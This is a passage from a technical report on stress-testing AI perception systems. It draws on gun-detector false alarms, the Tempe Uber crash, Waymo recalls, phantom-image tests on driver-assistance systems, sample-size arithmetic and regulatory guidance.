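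To measure how often a detector raises false alerts in normal use, testers have to run it on ordinary footage, because staged scenes can't provide that rate. They should report false alerts per camera-day, both before and after human review. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per camera per year, they would need about 1,100 camera-days without a false alert, which is about what 37 cameras record in a month. The number of staged guns also matters, because even if the detector found all 30 guns in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

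Finally, the test should cover everyone who handles an alert. Testers could issue a false alert after school hours, have the safety office cancel it, and check whether every recipient sees the cancellation and whether anyone still calls the police. Dispatchers and officers should know about the drill in advance, and nobody should send armed officers. In its recommendations on the case, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers be told if a call began with an AI alert. Drills with a replica gun should measure how much time these checks add, because people could die if the response to a real gun is delayed.

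## Records and tests of driving systems that met unexpected road scenes

A gun detector can send a doubtful image to a person for review, but a driving system may have only a second or two to respond. Driving software usually works in three stages. Perception finds and labels objects, prediction estimates where each will go, and planning chooses the car's steering and speed. An unusual scene can cause an error at any stage, and official investigations and recall reports sometimes show which stage failed.

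### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The software used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures with laser light. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

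The software predicted an object's path from its earlier tracked positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, but it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
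|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
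| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman's successive positions formed a path across the road, but each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and started tracking her again. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would move along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to the label. It did not predict that she would be in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact.

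The planning software then added a delay. Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the supervisor took over. Uber added this pause out of concern about false alarms. After the pause, the software would brake at the maximum allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. In Tempe it could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

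Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the software had labelled the woman a bicycle and predicted she would stay in the next lane.

According to the NTSB, the system failed to label her a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The bicycle may have contributed too, since a person and a bicycle side by side fit neither label well. The investigators named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. The supervisor had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and they concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. They also criticised Uber's safety culture.

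Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal, and to brake without the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show which change would have been enough.

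### A pickup that did not go where it pointed

In the Tempe crash, wrong labels led to wrong predictions, but a prediction can also be wrong when the label is right. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

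According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the wheels at the back of the towed pickup were turned, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared turning lane in the middle of the road, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo cars were approaching from behind.

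A vehicle's orientation is normally good evidence of its direction of travel, and a towed vehicle normally follows the one in front. The pickup broke both patterns. Waymo reported that its software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's future motion, but did not specify the path it predicted. If the predicted direction of a vehicle were off by 20 degrees, its predicted position after 30 metres of travel would be about 10 metres, or nearly three lanes, to one side of its true position.

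As far as the filing shows, the failure was in prediction, since Waymo did not report that the cars had missed or mislabelled the pickup. The company updated the software in all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024. It called the arrangement exceptionally rare, which is probably true. But the second collision shows that a whole fleet can share an error, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it.

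### Detecting a hazard without stopping for it

In some later cases, the cars detected the important object but still did the wrong thing. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the prediction software sometimes wrongly classed the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus, and the planning software gave this result priority over the stop arm.

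No collisions resulted, and Waymo fixed the software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a clearer example of a planning error. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could slow down without stopping. The software would have passed a test of whether it detects floods.

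### Closed freeways in 2026

When a road is closed, a lane that normally carries traffic no longer does. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers two groups of such cases. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo reported that the cars had not recognised the signs, which makes this a perception failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so the error could have been in perception, planning or both.

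The June update addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them more weight against other hazards, and making a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo then resumed freeway driving, but the problem came back in early November, when three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). In a traffic break, a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*. There is no sign, so drivers have to infer from the police car's movement that they should stay behind it.

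The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. That condition covers planning as well as perception.

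Waymo filed two more recalls later that month, the first of which concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which involved a collision or injury. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix, and the published descriptions do not distinguish perception errors from planning errors.

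The second recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car had probably recognised the gestures, since it followed them at first, so the difficulty seems to have been keeping to an instruction once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the cars for this fault on 6 November.

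### Why a low crash rate does not settle the matter

Waymo says, based on its own analysis, that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Potter. Even if these figures are right, the cars could still fail repeatedly at closed lanes. Most driving takes place on open roads, so such failures could have little effect on the overall crash rate, just as a bird classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on waterbirds on land. Entering a closed lane without a collision also isn't counted as a crash.

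Eleven incidents in about six weeks show that the fault recurs, but, as with the gun detectors, incidents alone do not give a failure rate. People drive into closed lanes too, so a comparison with human drivers would also need their rate. The crash comparison is so far the better evidence about overall safety, though the incidents are more useful for predicting where the next serious crash might happen.

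### Pictures of people, signs and roads

In tests, researchers have made driving systems respond to pictures as if they were real objects, an error that none of these recalls involved. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device that issues warnings. The Tesla braked for a projected image of a pedestrian and stopped in the road when a stop sign appeared briefly in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The Mobileye device gave false notifications about road signs.

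The team also trained four small networks that used a detected object's light, surface, setting and depth to classify it as real or phantom. Together they detected 99.4% of the phantoms in the test without rejecting a real object. The camera image therefore often contained the necessary information, although the commercial systems had not used it. Both commercial systems are now old, so these results do not show how current cars would respond.

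A picture can also hide an obstacle. In a 2025 video, the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot into a wall printed with an image of the road ahead, while a car with lidar stopped. The demonstration involved only one wall and two cars, but it illustrates why failing to brake for a wall that looks like open road is more dangerous than braking unnecessarily for a picture of a person.

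### Unknown objects and familiar objects in odd roles

Most benchmarks for unusual road scenes instead test how models handle objects that have no label. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), Chan, Lis and colleagues collected photographs of roads with animals, lost cargo and other things outside the 19 classes of a standard driving dataset. A model scores how anomalous each pixel is, and the benchmark compares the scores with hand-drawn outlines of the objects.

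One common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall. Testers lower the threshold until the model flags 95% of the pixels that belong to anomalies, then count the share of ordinary pixels it also flags. Suppose a picture has two million pixels and an unusual object covers 10,000 of them. Even at a false-positive rate of 5%, the model flags about 99,500 ordinary pixels along with 9,500 anomalous ones. Large objects dominate pixel counts, so the benchmark also scores whole objects.

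*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) marked objects with boxes instead of labelling individual pixels. It contains 1,500 real driving scenes with unusual objects, or common ones that look unusual. Detectors trained on ordinary driving data had an average recall of at most 12.8%, a score that combines how many objects they found with how well the boxes fitted. These detectors are also out of date, but such tests were built because detectors did worse on unusual objects than on ordinary ones.

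Handling an unknown object and handling a known object in an unusual role require different abilities. To avoid a mattress on the road, a car only has to recognize it as an obstacle. "Vehicle" was the right label for the towed pickup, but the usual assumptions about vehicles caused the trouble. A test of unknown objects would not penalize an anomaly detector for leaving the pickup unmarked, or for doing the same with the school bus, the cones and the officer, all of which a driving system should know well.

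An object's unusual role can also make it harmless. A bicycle on a car's roof rack will not move independently of the car, and drivers do not have to obey a stop sign lying on the back of a lorry. Even if a detector labels both correctly, the car can still brake unnecessarily. As with the misleading notes on household objects, the right response depends on what the sign is attached to.

### What other sensors add

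A single camera image shows what a surface looks like but gives only indirect evidence of its distance. Lidar measures distance from the time a pulse of light takes to return:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

A lidar pulse that returns after 400 nanoseconds has travelled 120 metres, so the surface is 60 metres away. The distances to points on a wall with a road printed on it all fit one upright plane, whereas a real road gets steadily further away. Lidar can also detect that an image of a person projected onto the road has no raised surface.

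Radar can use the change in frequency of the returning waves to measure how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car. It gives much less direct information about sideways movement, such as a person walking across the road, so the software has to compare positions over time. If the towed pickup's centre moves ten metres along the road in half a second, the pickup is travelling in that direction at 20 metres per second, whichever way its bonnet points.

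Additional sensors also help in the dark. According to the NTSB, radar detected the woman in Tempe 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar detected her 5.2 seconds before, but she becomes visible in the recording from the software's forward camera only about two seconds before.

These measurements show where objects are and how they move, but often not what they mean. Lidar can locate every cone in a row without showing that the row closes a lane, and it can't distinguish a genuine stop sign from a good printed copy on a board of the same shape. Waymo's cars, which carry cameras, lidar and radar, still entered closed lanes.

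Sensors can also disagree. Suppose a camera image is 50 times more likely if a real person is ahead than if there is only a picture of one, while the lidar reading is 1,000 times more likely if there is only a picture. If both were equally likely beforehand, the odds of a real person are 50 to 1,000, a probability of about 5%. The car should probably still slow down, because hitting a person is so much worse than slowing down needlessly. The calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, which may not be true in heavy rain or fog.

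In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected an object, and their detections differed only in how it was classified. But the software treated the lidar detection as a new object with no history or known speed. Keeping a single track with an uncertain label would have preserved the object's history. Uber later changed the software to retain that history, which had much the same effect.

The Volvo that Uber used had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was partly because the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands if the two systems disagreed, and partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably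 optimistic. Uber and Volvo later solved both problems and kept the emergency braking on.

### What a driving stress test needs

Each unusual scene needs a matched ordinary scene for comparison. The examples below come from recorded failures and from tests with pictures.

| Unusual scene | Matched ordinary scene | Correct manoeuvre in the unusual scene |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed backwards at an angle, partly in the next lane | Pickup towed in a straight line | Slow down and keep clear of the pickup |
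| Person pushing a bicycle across the road at night | Cyclist riding along the next lane | Brake early |
| Bicycle on a car's roof rack | Same car with an empty rack | Follow normally |
| Stop sign on a billboard or the back of a lorry | Stop sign at a junction | Continue |
| Wall printed with an image of the road | Open road | Stop |
| Officer holding traffic back at a green light | Green light without an officer | Stop |
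| Lorry hides the officer after the signal to stop | Officer stays visible | Stay stopped |
| Cones closing an empty freeway lane | Cones on the hard shoulder | Stay out of the lane |
| Police car weaving across the lanes with its lights on | Police car driving normally | Stay behind it |

Most of these scenes have to be sequences, because a still image cannot show that the pickup is moving along the road, that an officer gave a signal three seconds ago, or that a label keeps changing. Testers also need to supply matching data for every sensor, since a video without lidar would unfairly disadvantage a car that relies on lidar. Dummies and props on a closed track provide matching data directly. Simulation allows many more variations in speed and angle, as long as it includes realistic sensor errors.

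The score should depend on what the car does and when. Detecting the flooded lane was not enough, and in Tempe a car that tracked the object accurately could have stopped in time without identifying it. For each scene, testers can calculate the last moment when braking within the system's normal limits would still prevent a collision, such as the 2.1 seconds in the Tempe case, and require the car to respond before then. They should record unnecessary braking separately, because it can cause rear-end crashes and fear of it led Uber to hold back its system's braking. Recording labels and predicted paths would help engineers find the cause of a failure, but a car should not pass just because it labeled an object correctly.

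The test should include some closures that are missing from the car's map and from any list of planned roadworks. One of Waymo's remedies in June was to improve how it identified planned construction zones in advance, which does not help when police have just closed a lane. If remote staff can help the car, the test should include them and measure how long their help takes.

Testers should repeat the whole set of scenes after every software release. The school-bus fault appeared only after an update to how the system predicted other road users would behave, and cars entered closed lanes again within months of an update meant to prevent this. Testers should also keep some scenes hidden from the developers, since software that has learned to handle a pickup at one angle may still fail with a caravan at another.

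## What a stress test for one domain requires

The medical, surveillance and driving tests need different scenes, but testers can build all three in the same way:

1. State the task and what each kind of error costs. Missing a gun and sending police after a snack bag are both errors, but plain accuracy counts them as equal.
2. List plausible conflicts of each kind: between cues, between parts, with the setting, with written words and with familiar facts. Good places to look are incident records, specialists' experience and the system's own mistakes.
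3. Collect real cases, each with a matched ordinary one, and make edited pairs where real cases are too rare.
4. Have people check every image without knowing the intended answer.
5. Before running the system, fix the questions, the rules for answering "unsure" and the pass criterion.
6. For each type of conflict, report accuracy, prior-following errors, other errors and "unsure" answers, and give the matching figures for ordinary images.

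The fifth step matters because testers who have already seen the results can pick the wording that gives the score they want. Wording can change the score a lot, as it did with the swapped image quarters. At least some questions should have more than two answers, because on a yes/no question every wrong answer about a conflict image is also the usual answer.

The test needs to limit how often a system can answer "unsure", because a system that always gives that answer makes no errors but classifies nothing. A pass criterion might allow wrong answers on at most 1% of images of each conflict type and "unsure" on at most 5% of ordinary images. The limit depends on the domain, since a car that stops on a freeway because its classifier answered "unsure" creates a new hazard.

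### How many cases each conflict needs

Suppose a system makes no errors on *n* independent cases of one type. If its true failure rate were *p*, the probability of such a clean result would be:

probability of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier passes all *n* test cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* that makes the probability of seeing no failures 5%. This bound is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers therefore need about 300 cases with no failures.

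A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. The table compares three tests. Passing any one of them shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% | over 99% |

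A developer with a good system therefore has a reason to pay for the larger test. But testers have to choose the number of cases before they start. If they add more after each failure until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

These numbers are for one type of conflict, so ten types need about 3,000 cases. Spreading 300 cases evenly over ten types would leave 30 for each, and even with no failures among those 30, the true failure rate for that type could still be about 10%. The cases must also be independent. Five edits of one photograph, or five slices from one patient's scan, provide less evidence than five separate cases because the system is likely to get them all right or all wrong.

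### Rare conditions and how much they count

For some conflicts, it is hard to find 300 real cases. About one person in 10,000 has mirrored organs, so a hospital that scans 100,000 patients can expect to find about ten cases, and finding 300 would take about three million patients. Horseshoe kidneys occur in about one person in 500, so finding 300 cases would take about 150,000 patients. A random sample of 300 patients has only a 3% chance of including anyone with mirrored organs.

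The best compromise is probably a large set of edited images and as many real cases as hospitals can pool. Comparing a system's results on the two shows whether the edited images are a fair substitute. If a system failed on 2% of edited scans but on nine of 30 real ones (30%), the edited scans would be missing something important.

Rarity also affects how much each type should count. The error rates in this example are invented.

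| Anatomy | Patients in 100,000 | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 99,790 | 1% | 998 |
| Horseshoe kidney | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Mirrored organs | 10 | 90% | 9 |

If all errors were equally harmful, the developer should work on typical scans first, because lowering their error rate from 1% to 0.9% would prevent about 100 errors, while the two rare groups together have only 49. That order would be wrong if errors on rare anatomy do much more harm. If an error about mirrored organs were 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the nine errors of that kind would matter almost as much as the 998 on typical scans.

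Testers should report both the weighted total and the separate rates. The total estimates the overall harm, but it can hide poor results on a rare group, as it did with the waterbirds.

### When an image generator makes the test

Editing can supply hundreds of rare cases, but image generators have trouble with unusual things too. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini to make 936 candidate conflict images for experiments in which the prompt included examples. Only 510 (54.5%) passed review by two people.

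| Edited property | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| Position relative to another object | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |
| Direction the object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
| Colour | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |

At the acceptance rate for legs, 300 usable images would require about 820 candidates. Wang and colleagues think the generator may favour familiar arrangements, much as vision-language models do. The rejections don't prove this, because the reviewers also rejected images that were blurred, ambiguous or visibly edited.

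Strict review makes it more likely that a wrong answer is due to the model. It also leaves only the clearest images, so the model may do worse on real images than on the test, since a sixth finger can be half hidden in a real image. Reviewers can partly correct for this by recording why they rejected each image and keeping a separate set of unclear cases where "unsure" is an acceptable answer.

Choosing images because a model failed on them causes a more serious problem. Such a collection helps find weaknesses, but the failure rate on it depends mostly on how the testers chose the images. The rule of 3 ÷ n doesn't apply either, since it assumes cases drawn without regard to the result.

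Editing can also leave traces, such as an unnaturally smooth patch of fur. If only the conflict images have them, a model could learn to associate smooth fur with an unusual answer, or the traces could cause errors that the conflict alone would not. Wang and colleagues therefore had Gemini generate or regenerate the ordinary images too, so that both kinds came from the same source.

Matching the source is not always enough. In Wang and colleagues' test of direction, objects in the ordinary images faced front, back, left or right, and only objects in the edited images faced up or down. Qwen3-VL 32B scored 93.3% on the ordinary images and 45.9% on the edited ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap could come from expectations about particular objects, a general difficulty with "up" and "down", or both. Adding ordinary pictures of things that normally point up, such as rockets, would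 help separate the two causes.

### Searching for conflicts nobody has listed

A stress test depends on its list of conflicts, and people tend to list the ones they can already imagine. A program can extend the list by experimenting on the classifier. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes one built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a classifier and a target such as "teddy bear", the program generates and edits pictures, records the classifier's scores and proposes what the scores depend on.

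The program then tests its explanation. If the explanation is that the classifier gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings, a second copy of the language model writes descriptions of new pictures with and without such a setting, and an image generator makes the pictures. If the two groups don't get clearly different scores, the program revises the explanation and tries again, usually for two to four rounds. In this example, the high scores turned out to be for pictures of children playing with the bear, not for classrooms in general.

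To check the method against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with deliberate weaknesses of 18 types, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. The program's explanations predicted the classifiers' scores better than explanations from earlier methods did. In ten more classifiers, the score depended on two attributes. The program found both attributes in 80% of cases when the classifier required both, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

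It also found weaknesses in widely used models. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and a version of the YOLOv8 detector trained for driving relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A car that relied on crosswalks in this way would be worst at detecting people who cross elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did.

The program can only test what its generator can draw, and this limit matters because Wang and colleagues rejected many leg edits. Its language model also has priors, and it did worse on weaknesses that ran against common associations. This kind of search is therefore best for adding types to the list. Testers still need fresh cases to measure how often the system fails on a new type.

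Another proposal starts from rules that people can state. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) use the example that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. They would use linear probes to read "red" and "octagonal" from inside a network, then combine these with the network's own output for "stop sign". In one version of the arithmetic, the degree to which the network breaks the rule is:

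violation = red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign)

If the network's values for red, octagonal and stop sign are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.5. The attack looks for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the violation large. It succeeds only if the network still detects red and octagonal but no longer detects a stop sign, which points to a fault in how the network combines them. An ordinary attack could instead succeed by making the network miss the red, and therefore the stop sign.

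Dankworth and Schwalbe describe planned experiments but report no results, and their altered images would usually be adversarial perturbations rather than semantic conflicts. Their rules may be more useful to a tester, because an image that visibly breaks one is a candidate for the list. The tester must also decide the right answer for each such image. Under another of Dankworth and Schwalbe's rules, a sign that is not octagonal is not a stop sign. But Wang and colleagues edited stop signs into diamonds and still treated them as stop signs, and a driver who met one would be wise to stop.

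### What the rules ask for

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, published draft guidance on AI in these devices in January 2025 that covers several of these steps. It recommends setting performance criteria in advance, reporting confidence intervals, and reporting results separately for important patient groups, sites and types of equipment. Test data should be independent of the training data, for example from other hospitals. The draft also warns about misleading cues, such as a ruler that appears in all the photographs of diseased skin, and suggests telling users when the training data included few patients with a rare form of a disease.

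The draft is not binding, so it cannot require conflict images. A developer could also report results by sex, age and hospital without learning how the device handles a horseshoe kidney, because every group would have too few such patients to affect the figures. Finishing this guidance is one of the FDA's main priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

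The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in devices, which would include many vision-language models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposed scheme, which rates risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. This resembles the first step of the procedure and would justify testing a device that orders treatment more strictly than one that drafts a report.

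Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It mentions adversarial examples but not images that contradict an expectation, and it sets no number of test cases or failure rate. The article does not prescribe a conflict test, though one would be a sensible way to show compliance.

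The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies access to technical standards before the rules take effect. Those standards could still include tests with conflict images.

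The high-risk rules cover surveillance unevenly. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists biometrics, education and border control among the fields covered. A camera system that identifies people by their faces, like the one that logged an advertisement as a jaywalker, would generally count as biometric, but a gun detector that identifies nobody probably would not. The education category mainly concerns admissions, grading and exams, so a gun detector in a school may fall outside these rules. In the United States, the SAFETY Act designation that Omnilert holds is voluntary.

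Driving has two standards that come closer to the problem. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design cannot handle the scene, as with much of what went wrong in Tempe. Developers following it sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then reduce the hazardous ones, including those not yet known. Under UL 4600, developers write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and the standard includes long lists of hazards to consider. Both leave the choice of scenes and pass marks largely to the developer, and neither requires a set of conflict images. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

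### The objection that the list is never complete

One objection to stress tests is that they are worse than useless, because a pass gives people unwarranted confidence in the system. Nobody can list every strange thing a camera might see, and a developer could train a system on the listed conflicts until it passes without fixing its other weaknesses.

The objection holds for a test that a system passes, since a clean result on 300 mirrored scans doesn't show how the system would handle horseshoe kidneys. It is much weaker when a system fails, because failure on one type is enough to show that the system needs work or a warning, however many other types are missing from the test. The mirrored scans, for example, exposed a reliance on position that could also affect patients with other unusual arrangements.

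Testing types of scene instead of single images also shortens the list. A towed pickup, a bicycle on a roof rack and a stop sign on the back of a lorry all belong to one type, familiar objects in unusual roles. Testers can hold back one kind of scene from each type, such as the bicycle on a roof rack, and see whether a system trained on the others handles it correctly. If it doesn't, the developer has probably corrected the system's errors only on the kinds of scene used in training.

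Monitoring can then find types of conflict that are missing from the list. The FDA's final guidance of August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, covers software changes that a company plans and describes in advance. Such a plan could include adding each newly found conflict to the test that the company repeats after every update.

Incident records can give a rough estimate of how often new incidents will be of types not yet recorded. Under Good–Turing estimation, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If 200 incidents include 12 types that have occurred only once, that chance is about 6%. The estimate covers only failures that somebody notices. It also comes too late to help whoever was harmed in the first incident of each type, which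 is a reason to test foreseeable conflicts before the system is in use.
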